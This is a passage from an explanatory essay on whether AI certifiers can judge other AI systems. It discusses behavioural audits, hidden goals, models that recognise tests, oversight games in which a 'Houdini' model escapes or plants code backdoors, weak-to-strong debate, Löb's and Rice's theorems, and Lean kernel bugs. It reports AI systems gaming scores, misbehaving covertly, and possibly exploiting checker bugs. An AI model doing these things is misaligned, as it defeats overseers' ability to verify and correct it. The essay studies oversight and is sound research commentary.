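Only about 14% of the rejected systems are unsafe. Among the approved systems, about 0.2% are unsafe (20 of 9,425), compared with 1% without a check. The certifier blocks four-fifths of the unsafe systems, along with 495 harmless ones.

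People could catch the false alarms by auditing every rejected system themselves. At $300,000 each, the low end of the estimate by Brundage and colleagues for a light audit, 575 audits would cost about $170 million, compared with $3 billion for all 10,000 candidates. This makes a good case for using AI as a first filter. But these audits would miss the 20 unsafe systems that the AI wrongly passed, because those are among the 9,425 that nobody examines again.

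The figures also depend heavily on what share of candidates is unsafe. If the share were 10% instead of 1%, about 64% of the rejections would be correct, but 2.3% of the approved systems would be unsafe. Nobody knows the real share. METR warns against estimating the share from its transcripts, because it searched for suspicious ones.

More fundamentally, the 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate are for single transcripts, but a certifier has to judge whole systems. An audit like Anthropic's produces about 2,100 conversations per model. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfectly safe model would set off about 105 alarms, so a certifier that rejected models after one alarm would reject all of them. If an unsafe model misbehaved in 1% of its conversations and the auditor caught 80% of those, the expected total would be about 121 alarms. If the errors are independent, the count varies by about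 10 in either direction by chance, so it hardly distinguishes the two models. Someone has to look at what set off the alarms, as the human auditor did with the saboteurs. A model that misbehaved in 10% of its conversations would set off about 262 alarms, enough to distinguish it from the safe model by the count alone. The error rate for whole systems could therefore be much lower or much higher than the rate for transcripts.

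The table also assumes that each candidate gets one attempt, but a developer whose system is rejected can change it slightly and submit it again. If an unsafe system had an independent 20% chance of passing each time, it would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Real attempts would not be independent, because the certifier would often make the same judgement again, but a developer could also learn from each rejection. A certifier would have to limit resubmissions, or at least take earlier rejections into account.

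### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Better auditors would improve these numbers. But *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests, however well designed, cannot support some of the claims regulators care about most.

Suppose Marlow, the shop's customer service agent, has a hidden goal but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Its test results will be identical to those of an agent with no hidden goal. The effect can be written as

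odds after testing = odds before testing × P(results | hidden goal) / P(results | no hidden goal).

If both kinds of agent would produce the same results, the fraction equals 1, and even 40,000 clean conversations do not change the odds. The rule that n clean tests put the failure rate below about 3/n does not help either, because it holds only if the agent behaves the same way with real customers as in tests.

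Leading models already recognise many tests. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it might be in a test. According to the news site Transformer, the evaluator Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests therefore "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment." OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company thinks Astra is better aligned, but cautions that the lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

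Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for measuring bias or robustness and for showing that a model has some ability, since a model that does something once can do it. They object to using them to support claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective or is not deceptive. They call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim, though a fragile claim may still be true. By this standard, Marlow's certificate can report that the agent gave three unjustified refunds in 40,000 conversations, but it shouldn't state that Marlow has no hidden goals.

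Seth and Sankarapu want claims that a model lacks some property to be backed by evidence from inside the model. An evaluator would train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict that property. It would then alter parts of the model to see whether the behaviour changed, and compare the model before and after safety training. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. If a certifier caught 95% of unsafe systems with the same false alarm rate, it would approve only 5 of the 100 unsafe candidates in the example above, and about half of its rejections would be correct. But the probes achieved their results under laboratory conditions, with access that outside evaluators rarely get. A certifier that could read weights in a sealed environment would have that access.

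The argument against behavioural tests is fully convincing only if the model hides perfectly. Suppose a model with a hidden goal gives itself away in one test in a thousand. Its chance of getting through 2,100 tests without a slip is 0.999²¹⁰⁰, or about 12%, so a clean record cuts the odds of a hidden goal by a factor of about eight. Tests therefore provide some evidence as long as concealment sometimes fails, and evaluators can make it fail more often by making tests harder to tell from real use. Further training can also bring out abilities that a model has been hiding, although it sometimes improves the scores of honest models too. But nobody can work out the rate of slips from a clean record, and the rate probably falls as models get better at recognising tests. The claim that tests "cannot verify" safety is too strong for today's models, but it may become more accurate over time.

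Another objection is that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices based on probabilities, without proof that nothing will go wrong. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how those products fail and that physics and chemistry limit their operating conditions, whereas advanced AI has no such limits yet.

Internal evidence might be just as fragile. A probe might respond to something that tends to accompany deception rather than to deception itself, and if a certifier required models to pass the probe, developers would have a reason to train models to pass it. The weak results of the internal tools in AuditBench add to this doubt. Seth and Sankarapu therefore ask for several kinds of evidence that have to agree. They propose a voluntary trial, and say that if it fails, governments should ask developers to support narrower claims.

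A certifier could also limit the damage a system can do, rather than rely on claims about its hidden goals. Marlow can only read the order database and can't refund more than €50, and evaluators can check both limits without knowing its motives. This works well for a shop assistant. It is much harder for an agent that writes a company's software, because the agent can't be useful without access that also makes it dangerous.

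Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence. Anthropic's audit does not meet that condition, because its saboteurs were not trying to hide.

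## Can a certifier judge systems more capable than itself?

A thoroughly vetted certifier will probably be out of date, because vetting takes time. Suppose researchers spend two years testing one model, studying its internals and trying to corrupt it, before a government gives its verdicts legal force. By then, developers will be submitting systems two years newer, which the certifier may be too weak to judge. The government could replace it with a model as capable as those systems, but the replacement would be as hard to vet as they are.

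How serious this dilemma is depends on how much ability it takes to judge a system, compared with the ability the system has.

### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 takes some patience with pen and paper, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a laptop can still multiply the factors almost instantly, while finding them may be beyond any computer. Similarly, a mathematical proof may take years to find, but a small program can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones, even if whoever wrote the proof was far more capable than the program or was trying to cheat.

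If every candidate came with a proof of its safety, an old and simple certifier would be enough. But safety is usually the wrong kind of claim for a short check:

- Unsafe: there is an input x on which the system does harm.
- Safe: there is no such x.

Anyone who finds an input that causes harmful output can give it to the certifier, which runs the system and looks at the result. Nothing so short can show that no input causes harmful output. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, so nobody can try them all. A proof could cover them all at once, but nobody can yet write one for a chatbot. Even harmful output can be hard to recognize. If the system writes 10,000 lines of code with a subtle flaw, a weak certifier could try exactly the right input, examine the code and miss the flaw.

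Breaking a weak judge's task into easier questions can help it. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel room from 15 March. A language model extracts only simple facts, such as prices and dates, and a logic program checks them against the rules. The total of $750 passes, but the dates fail. The logic program ignores the agent's explanations, so persuasive ones can't change the result. Using this method, a judge with 7 billion parameters detected deception by agents ten times its size with over 90% accuracy.

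This is encouraging, but Zhou and colleagues took the majority vote of three leading models as the right answer. The small judge's accuracy therefore measures how often it agreed with stronger models, and repeating their mistakes would raise its score. The method also needs a precise specification, and Zhou and colleagues describe translating requirements into rules as the main bottleneck.

A capable judge can also fail because it doesn't know what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a signal that a 20-line program could detect perfectly. The models averaged 60.9%, when guessing would give about 50%, but were almost perfect once told what to compare. More capable models did not clearly do better, though a sample of nine could show only a large effect. An old certifier might therefore improve a lot if people kept telling it what to look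 for.

A certifier could also require the candidate to help verify its own claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If each check passed a false claim at most half the time, and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass 20 checks less than once in a million attempts (2⁻²⁰). A certifier could use this protocol for narrow claims, such as that a program never deletes a file. Nobody knows of a check with a similar guarantee for the claim that a system has no hidden goals.

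### Four games of oversight

For claims without a short check, researchers have to measure how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with four games. In each game, a "Guard" tries to prevent or detect something that a "Houdini", named after the escape artist, tries to get away with. Every model played both roles and received a separate rating for each, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

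P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model has mastered the game. The Guard and the Houdini can have different lines, and a weak overseer has a good chance if the Guard's line starts higher and rises faster.

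From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability.

| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them one by one | The villagers try to identify it and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | Judges which answer is correct | 51.7% |
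| Backdoor Code | Hides a malicious flaw in a working program | Decides whether the program has one | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Tries to stop it | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The other rates are very low for a certifier, even with the best number of intermediate overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger model. The rates fall further as the capability gap widens.

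The trends are more encouraging than the rates. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but not better Houdinis, and in Mafia, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did. In Backdoor Code, the game closest to a certifier's job, Houdinis gained more, but stronger Houdinis won more often only because they wrote more backdoors that worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it.

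The exact percentages deserve little weight. The 14 models, all from early 2025 or before, had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolated. The models had also been told to play their roles, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. On the other hand, a Guard in Backdoor Code only read the program five times and took a majority vote. A certifier could run a candidate thousands of times and examine its internals, and most candidates would presumably not be trying to deceive it.

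### Borrowing ability from stronger models

A weak overseer might do better with help from a strong model. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two strong models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. In early experiments, debate clearly helped the judge when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but it helped much less, or not at all, when the judge could see everything.

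*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which one model proposes an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether to accept the answer. In three of five pairings of models, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when it heard only the proposer, and a single round of criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In the other two pairings, the judge did much less checking with a critic than without one, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

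A certifier could use a critic in the same way, but the critic would have to be more capable than the certifier, so it would probably be less thoroughly vetted. This matters little when the critic finds a harmful input, because the certifier can try that input for itself. If the critic finds nothing, the certifier has to trust that the critic searched properly.

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training by training a model at the level of GPT-4 on answers from one at the level of GPT-2. The stronger model did substantially better than its teacher. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that the teacher's errors can pass to the student and grow when the data changes, and that keeping only the answers that were probably right improved results. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that using too many of the teacher's answers can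 eliminate the gain. In 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 beat a human team at improving the method, but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic also found the copies gaming the score in ways it had not anticipated. Improving this method might help people build a strong certifier, but it doesn't enable a weak one to judge whether a strong candidate is safe.

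Experiments on oversight can also make a weak judge look better than it is. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a well-known experiment in which people working with an AI model did better than either did alone. It suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That works when people know things the model doesn't, but it stops being oversight as the model overtakes them. In a new experiment, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

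A certifier could have a similar weakness. If 1% of candidates are unsafe, a certifier that approves everything it can't understand could be right about 99% of the time and still miss every unsafe one. Its accuracy on ordinary candidates would not reveal this. People would have to test it on unsafe systems that are more capable than it is. They would also have to make it reject a candidate or call for human help when it can't tell whether the candidate is safe.

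### Comparing a new version with an old one

A weak certifier is in a better position when a developer updates a system that already has a certificate. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge doesn't have to be more capable than a model to notice that the model has changed. It only has to make the same errors each time. If the true scores of the two versions are s₁ and s₂, and the judge's error is b, then the measured change is

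(s₂ + b) − (s₁ + b) = s₂ − s₁,

and the error cancels out.

Kaplan tried this on two small models after training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One set of 30 questions, each asked in six wordings, tested whether a model would seek more resources or autonomy than its task required. The method could detect changes of about 3 percentage points in a model that started near the top of the scale and 6 to 11 points in less consistent ones. Most of the noise came from variability in the models, so asking more questions improved the results more than using a better judge would have.

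The experiment also showed how easily a test can miss a change. When three-quarters of its training examples were harmful, one model that could reason before answering showed no detectable change in its answers with reasoning switched on. With reasoning off, its answers were about 30 points worse than those of the same model trained on correct advice. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a certifier would have to test a candidate in every setting the certificate covers.

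The errors cancel only if they stay the same. A much more capable version might be more persuasive or misbehave in ways the judge can't recognise, either of which would change b. The method is therefore most reliable for small updates, where the capability gap matters least. Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each make a model 2 points worse could all pass unnoticed and leave it 20 points worse, unless the certifier also compares each version with the first one it approved.

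### Candidates that recognise tests

Comparing versions does not help against a model that behaves well only in tests, and newer models are better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which were tests. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

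A gap in ability could hurt a certifier most when it tests a candidate in invented situations. Every detail has to be realistic, including a customer's typing errors and the dates on files, because the candidate needs to find only one mistake to recognize the test. A certifier weaker than the candidate might miss such mistakes. It could reduce the problem by building tests from records of real use, but it would have few such records for a new kind of system.

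Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or behave differently when they do. The evidence on whether they behave differently is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test led to more covert misbehaviour. But Kaplan cites other work in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would.

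A certifier can't rely on candidates to mention that they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose internals are open to researchers. All six distinguished tests from ordinary use in their internal activity, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test gave no sign that the model had recognised a test. The internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention one. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. A certifier would also need the option to decline, and a government would have to decide whether a candidate that nobody can assess may be deployed.

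### How newer systems could become harder to audit

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies more than twenty ways in which people could lose the ability to oversee AI systems. One is that a system recognises when it is being tested. The researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities. Their main conclusion is that today's oversight methods depend on features of current systems that will probably disappear unless developers act to keep them.

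The most useful of these features is that models reason in text that people and other models can read. Future models might do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down. They might also store memories as numbers instead of notes, or keep changing their weights after release. Methods for reading a model's internals could make up for some of these losses, but Taylor and colleagues think these methods are not yet mature enough.

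This is a forecast, and the experts disagreed about important parts of it, including whether internal reasoning will replace reasoning in text. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that existing techniques largely work well on today's models. Jordan Taylor, the lead author, writing personally on LessWrong, called current oversight "Not great, not terrible" and said researchers may be "playing on easy-mode today". The report's ratings of likelihood and severity cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research, so they don't apply to systems far more capable than people, which Taylor expects to be harder to oversee.

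These changes could matter for a certifier even if candidates became no more capable. A certifier vetted on its ability to read written reasoning might be useless for judging even a simple candidate that reasons internally. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers state which features their safety claims depend on, track those features, and forecast whether they will last. They also recommend keeping the most informative signals, such as written reasoning, out of training, so that models don't learn to make them look good. A certifying authority could require both for approval. It could also refuse to certify systems that its certifier can't read, which would preserve oversight for longer but give an advantage to developers in countries without such a rule. Otherwise, it would have to keep replacing the certifier and vet each successor.

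## Who certifies the certifier?

If people have to replace the certifier every year or two, they also have to decide who vets each replacement. The old certifier is an obvious choice because it works quickly and people already rely on it, but the new certifier would then deserve no more trust than the old one. Someone therefore must have vetted the old one properly, and if that was another AI, someone must have vetted that AI too.

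A chain of checks on certifiers can go back forever, form a loop, or stop somewhere. Nobody can carry out an endless series of checks. A loop is feasible but provides poor evidence. Suppose certifiers A and B approve each other. Two sound certifiers would do this, but so would two corrupt ones that wanted to stay in use, so people can't tell from the approvals which pair they have. If only one were corrupt, they might disagree, and people would need some other way to decide which to believe. A useful chain therefore has to stop at a root of trust that people accept for some reason other than a checker's approval.

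### Where the chain could stop

The chain of certification could end with people who test the certifier themselves. Nobody has certified these people, but their mistakes at least have different causes from an AI's. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) argues that a check is objective only if its errors are not correlated with those of the system it checks. By this standard, a physical measurement or the result of running a program qualifies, but a second language model doesn't, because its mistakes come from a similar process. Human testers who let AI read the results for them, as METR's investigators had to at OpenAI, would lose some of this independence.

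A track record is another possible stopping point, but it would take a long time to build. Suppose a certifier has judged 1,000 candidates, of which 1% were unsafe, and people later learn the truth about all of them. Only the ten unsafe candidates provide evidence of how well the certifier detects unsafe systems. Even if it caught all ten, its true detection rate could be as low as 74%, since a certifier with that rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). In practice, people would learn the truth about far fewer candidates, because a false pass can stay hidden for years. The next candidates may also be unlike the previous ones.

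The chain could also stop at a program short enough for people to read. In *formal proofs*, a discussion on a logicians' mailing list, one participant asked whether all checking has to end in some "core" that people accept as absolutely obvious, and whether anyone could reduce this core to its simplest possible form. Another pointed to software for checking mathematical proofs, in which people typically have to trust a few hundred or a few thousand lines of code.

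Finally, the chain could stop at a mathematical definition. Nobody has to check whether the definition of a prime number is true, because it only states what the term means. A definition can still be the wrong one for its purpose.

A certifier for all AI would almost certainly be a large neural network, with billions of weights that nobody can read line by line. People would have to vet it through testing and its track record, unless someone could prove mathematically that it works. Three theorems limit what such a proof could achieve.

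### No checker works for every program

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to every *non-trivial* property of what programs do, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem covers the property of never doing harm, but not properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check.

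The proof is short. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever does harm. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program Q that does two things:

1. Run M on w in a sealed environment, where M can't affect anything.
2. If M finishes, do something harmful.

Q does harm exactly when M finishes on w, so the checker's verdict on Q would reveal whether M finishes on w. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every M and w, so the checker can't exist.

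Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) give a more direct illustration in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. A candidate could contain a copy of the checker, run it on the candidate's own code, then misbehave if the checker approves it and behave well if the checker rejects it.

The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right about every program. It doesn't rule out a checker that rejects whatever it can't prove safe. Such a checker could avoid false passes completely, but would raise false alarms about safe programs whose safety it failed to prove. Nor does the theorem prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. If the last step of Marlow's refund code is

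refund = min(requested, 50),

then no refund exceeds €50, whatever amount a customer requests. One line of reasoning covers infinitely many inputs.

The lack of a general method for predicting every program doesn't make every aspect of a given program unpredictable. However complicated the model behind Marlow is, the €50 limit holds as long as every refund passes through that line. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* therefore concludes too much from Gödel's and Turing's results when it argues that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable.

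### A certifier can't vouch for its own reasoning

An ideal certifier might approve a system only after finding a proof of its safety in F, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. If F were inconsistent, these approvals would mean nothing, because F would prove every statement, including that every candidate is safe. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, implies that the certifier can't rule this out using F alone, provided that F is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic.

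Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F proved G, F could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false. F would then be inconsistent, so a consistent F cannot prove G. This reasoning can be carried out inside F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G.

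A certifier's inability to prove its own consistency is less damaging than it may seem, because such a proof would be worthless. An inconsistent system could produce one too. Mathematicians trust their usual axioms because the axioms seem plausible and have a track record of decades of use without contradiction.

Löb's theorem, proved by Martin Löb in 1955, is more troublesome for a certifier that chooses its own successor. For any statement P,

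if F proves "if F proves P, then P", then F proves P.

In other words, F can establish that a proof of P would be reliable only when F already proves P. It can't establish in general that whatever it proves is true. (Gödel's theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1.)

Suppose this ideal certifier is considering a successor that also approves systems after finding proofs in F. The old certifier can show that everything the successor approves will have a proof of safety. To conclude that the approved systems will be safe, it must infer "X is safe" from "F proves that X is safe" for systems not yet built. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this step in F. It could therefore refuse a successor that reasons exactly as it does. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The successor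 could use a weaker system of axioms that F can prove reliable, but its own successor would need a weaker one still, so each generation could prove less than the last.

*Working through a small tiling result*, an online post, reduces the problem to a program that should accept chocolate when someone offers it. The program should also accept a successor only if it is "good", meaning that it and all later successors will accept chocolate. If the program demands a proof that a successor is good, it rejects an exact copy of itself.

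The post proposes to solve this by redefining a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in this same new sense. The program can prove that it meets this definition because it never accepts a successor without such a proof, so it accepts its copy. But concluding that the chain will actually keep accepting chocolate still requires assuming that F's proofs are reliable. The post also acknowledges that the solution is brittle, because the program rejects a successor that would accept a proof that a proof exists instead of the proof itself.

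Another response is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best results, and define trust as not wanting to modify another agent when given the chance. They prove that under certain conditions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One condition is that outcomes depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. Another is, in effect, that the agent's separate decisions don't work against each other. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result because the agent trusts itself on the basis of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good."

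Even a better theorem of this kind would not make a certifier safe. An agent with bad goals may also keep them, so goal stability is useful only if people gave the first certifier good goals.

A certifier built from a language model would weigh evidence and sometimes be wrong. Like today's AI auditors, it would not search for proofs in F, so the Löbian obstacle would not stop it from approving a copy of itself. The obstacle is most relevant if future certifiers appoint each other and demand proof. When people choose the successor, they can assume that F is reliable, but they then depend on that assumption.

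### Does a tower of supervisors help?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that adding more AI supervisors can never solve the problem of who certifies the certifier. The paper considers AI systems that can carry out any computation, given enough memory, and can rewrite themselves. It applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe after the next rewrite, and concludes that no algorithm can determine in advance which systems have this property. A second AI that supervises the first, and also rewrites itself, has the same problem, as does a third that supervises the second. In any finite chain of supervisors, nobody has certified that the last one will stay reliable, and an infinite chain has no level at which certification becomes possible.

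According to Gumbau Mezquita, weaker supervisors don't help either, because a supervisor limited enough for its checks to be decidable examines only part of a system's behaviour and will miss violations outside that part.

Melo and colleagues start from the same theorem and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems, and propose building systems from parts already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve safety. One of their examples is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Training doesn't prevent the network from answering 1.3, but a final step that limits every answer to between 0 and 1 does. More generally, a filter could replace any output that breaks a rule with a harmless default. The filtered system is certain to obey the rule, as long as the model always finishes running and someone can write the rule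 as a program. Melo and colleagues consider writing the rule the main difficulty.

Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to be guaranteed to stop. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, but an agent that calls the network repeatedly might not. An earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), suggests a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, with around 32 possible final states for specialists to examine one by one. It suggests that checking should take about 2⁸⁰ steps rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2⁸⁰ steps would take a million computers, each performing a billion steps a second, about 38 years. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that making a question answerable in principle doesn't make the answer "safe".

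Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee of stopping helps only with one fixed system at a time. Checking that system may still take impossibly long, and no algorithm can certify a property for every finite system that might come next. This is correct, but a certifier that judges releases only has to judge the current version, and judge again when the developer changes something. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can exist for a fixed system at a single moment, but warns about the time between a change and the new verdict. The updated system would have to wait for approval before doing any work.

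The theorem about towers also assumes that supervisors rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a good supervisor has to be as expressive as the system it judges, but doesn't show that it has to rewrite itself. People could freeze a certifier's weights and replace them only after a review. Someone would still have to do the review, so the chain remains, but a frozen certifier can't drift from the version people tested.

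The argument against weak supervisors has a gap too. It assumes that a supervisor judges a system only by its behavior on a finite set of inputs, as in testing, but a supervisor can also read the code. Anyone who reads the last line of Marlow's refund program knows, without trying any inputs, that it never pays more than €50. A simple checker can also verify a fact about a much more complicated system if someone else supplies the proof.

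### Letting the candidate supply the proof

George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s as *proof-carrying code*. The person who will run a program first publishes a precise safety rule, such as "never read memory outside this area". The developer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient's computer works out from the program and the rule what the proof has to establish, and a small checker then checks each step of the proof.

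The recipient doesn't have to trust the developer, or the AI that wrote the program and found the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, the proof will normally no longer fit. If it still fits, the altered program also obeys the rule. But, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, an AI can't take a safe action if the proof that the action is safe is too long for the checker to accept.

Proof assistants, which are programs that help people write and check mathematical proofs, separate finding from checking in the same way. The *kernel* does the checking. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes two classic designs. In the first, the software can create an object of the type "theorem" only by calling a few trusted functions, each of which applies one rule of inference. The rest of the program can search for proofs by any method. In the second, the search produces a complete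 written proof, and an independent checker then checks it. The second design lets several people write checkers and run them all on the same proof.

Lean, a widely used proof assistant, follows the second design. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists a reference kernel written in C++ and independent kernels written in Rust and in Lean itself. It also invites anyone to submit more, because disagreements between kernels reveal bugs that no single kernel would reveal.

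A small kernel can still be wrong. On 22 July 2026, Lean fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, though only where attackers already had simpler methods. Six days later, Lean fixed a more serious bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that could be exploited even when proofs were checked with the tool Lean recommends for possibly dishonest ones. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the official kernel had accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, had also accepted it because of an unrelated bug.

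The postmortem attributes the official kernel's error to a missing check in the program rather than a flaw in Lean's logic. People could find the missing check and add it, but a certifier made of billions of weights may have no single place to look for an error or correct it. Bugs like this also create a risk of cheating, because a capable AI that had to supply a proof of its own safety might find it easier to look for a bug in the checker than to write a valid proof.

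A small kernel can also be the starting point for a much more capable checker. *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes eleven proof checkers, each accepting kinds of reasoning that the previous ones did not. Level 1 is simple enough for people to inspect, while Level 11 resembles a full theorem prover. For each higher level, the project proves that if the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement also has a Level 1 proof. Level 1 checks the proof of this claim for Level 2, Level 2 checks it for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11.

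This succession of ever more capable checkers leads back to something people can read. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it, because each level only has to prove that the next adds no conclusions that Level 1 couldn't reach by a longer route, not that its own conclusions are true. Nobody knows how to do the same for AI certifiers, because "safe to deploy" has no base standard as precise as "has a Level 1 proof".

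### Proving the wrong thing

A correct proof shows only that a program satisfies the statement somebody wrote down, and readers can misunderstand that statement. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows that Lean will accept a theorem displayed as 1 + 0 = 0 if an earlier line has redefined "+" to mean multiplication. Lean's kernel is correct to accept it, because 1 × 0 is 0, but a reader who missed the redefinition would think the theorem was about addition.

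Yin finds the same weakness in systems that use language models to write mathematical statements and Lean to check the proofs. The kernel ensures that each step is correct, but the only assurance that the statement is the right one and covers every case comes from the language model. In one of Yin's tests, a verifier that had passed all 42 of its unit tests still failed because the model it was supposed to check gave it the wrong subproblems. If a candidate writes its own specification, the certifier has to judge whether that specification is adequate, which no kernel can do.

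Even honest specialists can leave gaps in what they verify. In April 2026, *who watches the watchers* described tests of a Lean program for handling ZIP files, parts of which its developers had proved correct. Automated testing found that a 156-byte file could cause a memory error if its listed size for the compressed data was falsely set to about 2⁶⁴ bytes. That bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs had assumed to work. A second bug, which could make the program stop working, was in the part that opens archives, and the developers had proved nothing about how that part should handle a false size.

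The rule that Marlow never refunds more than €50 has similar problems. The specification has a gap, because a customer could ask for twenty refunds of €50 each and receive €1,000 without breaking the rule. The shop could add a limit per customer, but a dishonest customer might open several accounts. The proof could also rest on a false assumption about the world. If the payment service repeats a refund whenever the connection fails, Marlow might order one payment of €50 and the customer might receive two, even though the theorem about Marlow's code would still be true.

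People can repair gaps like these once they notice them. But nobody has a definition of "does not manipulate customers" that a program could check, so the certifier, or the people who vet it, would have to use judgement for such claims. People could therefore only estimate how likely each new certifier is to be reliable.

### Twenty handovers

Suppose each certifier vets its successor correctly with probability 0.98, and that errors are independent. The probability that twenty handovers in a row all go well is

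0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

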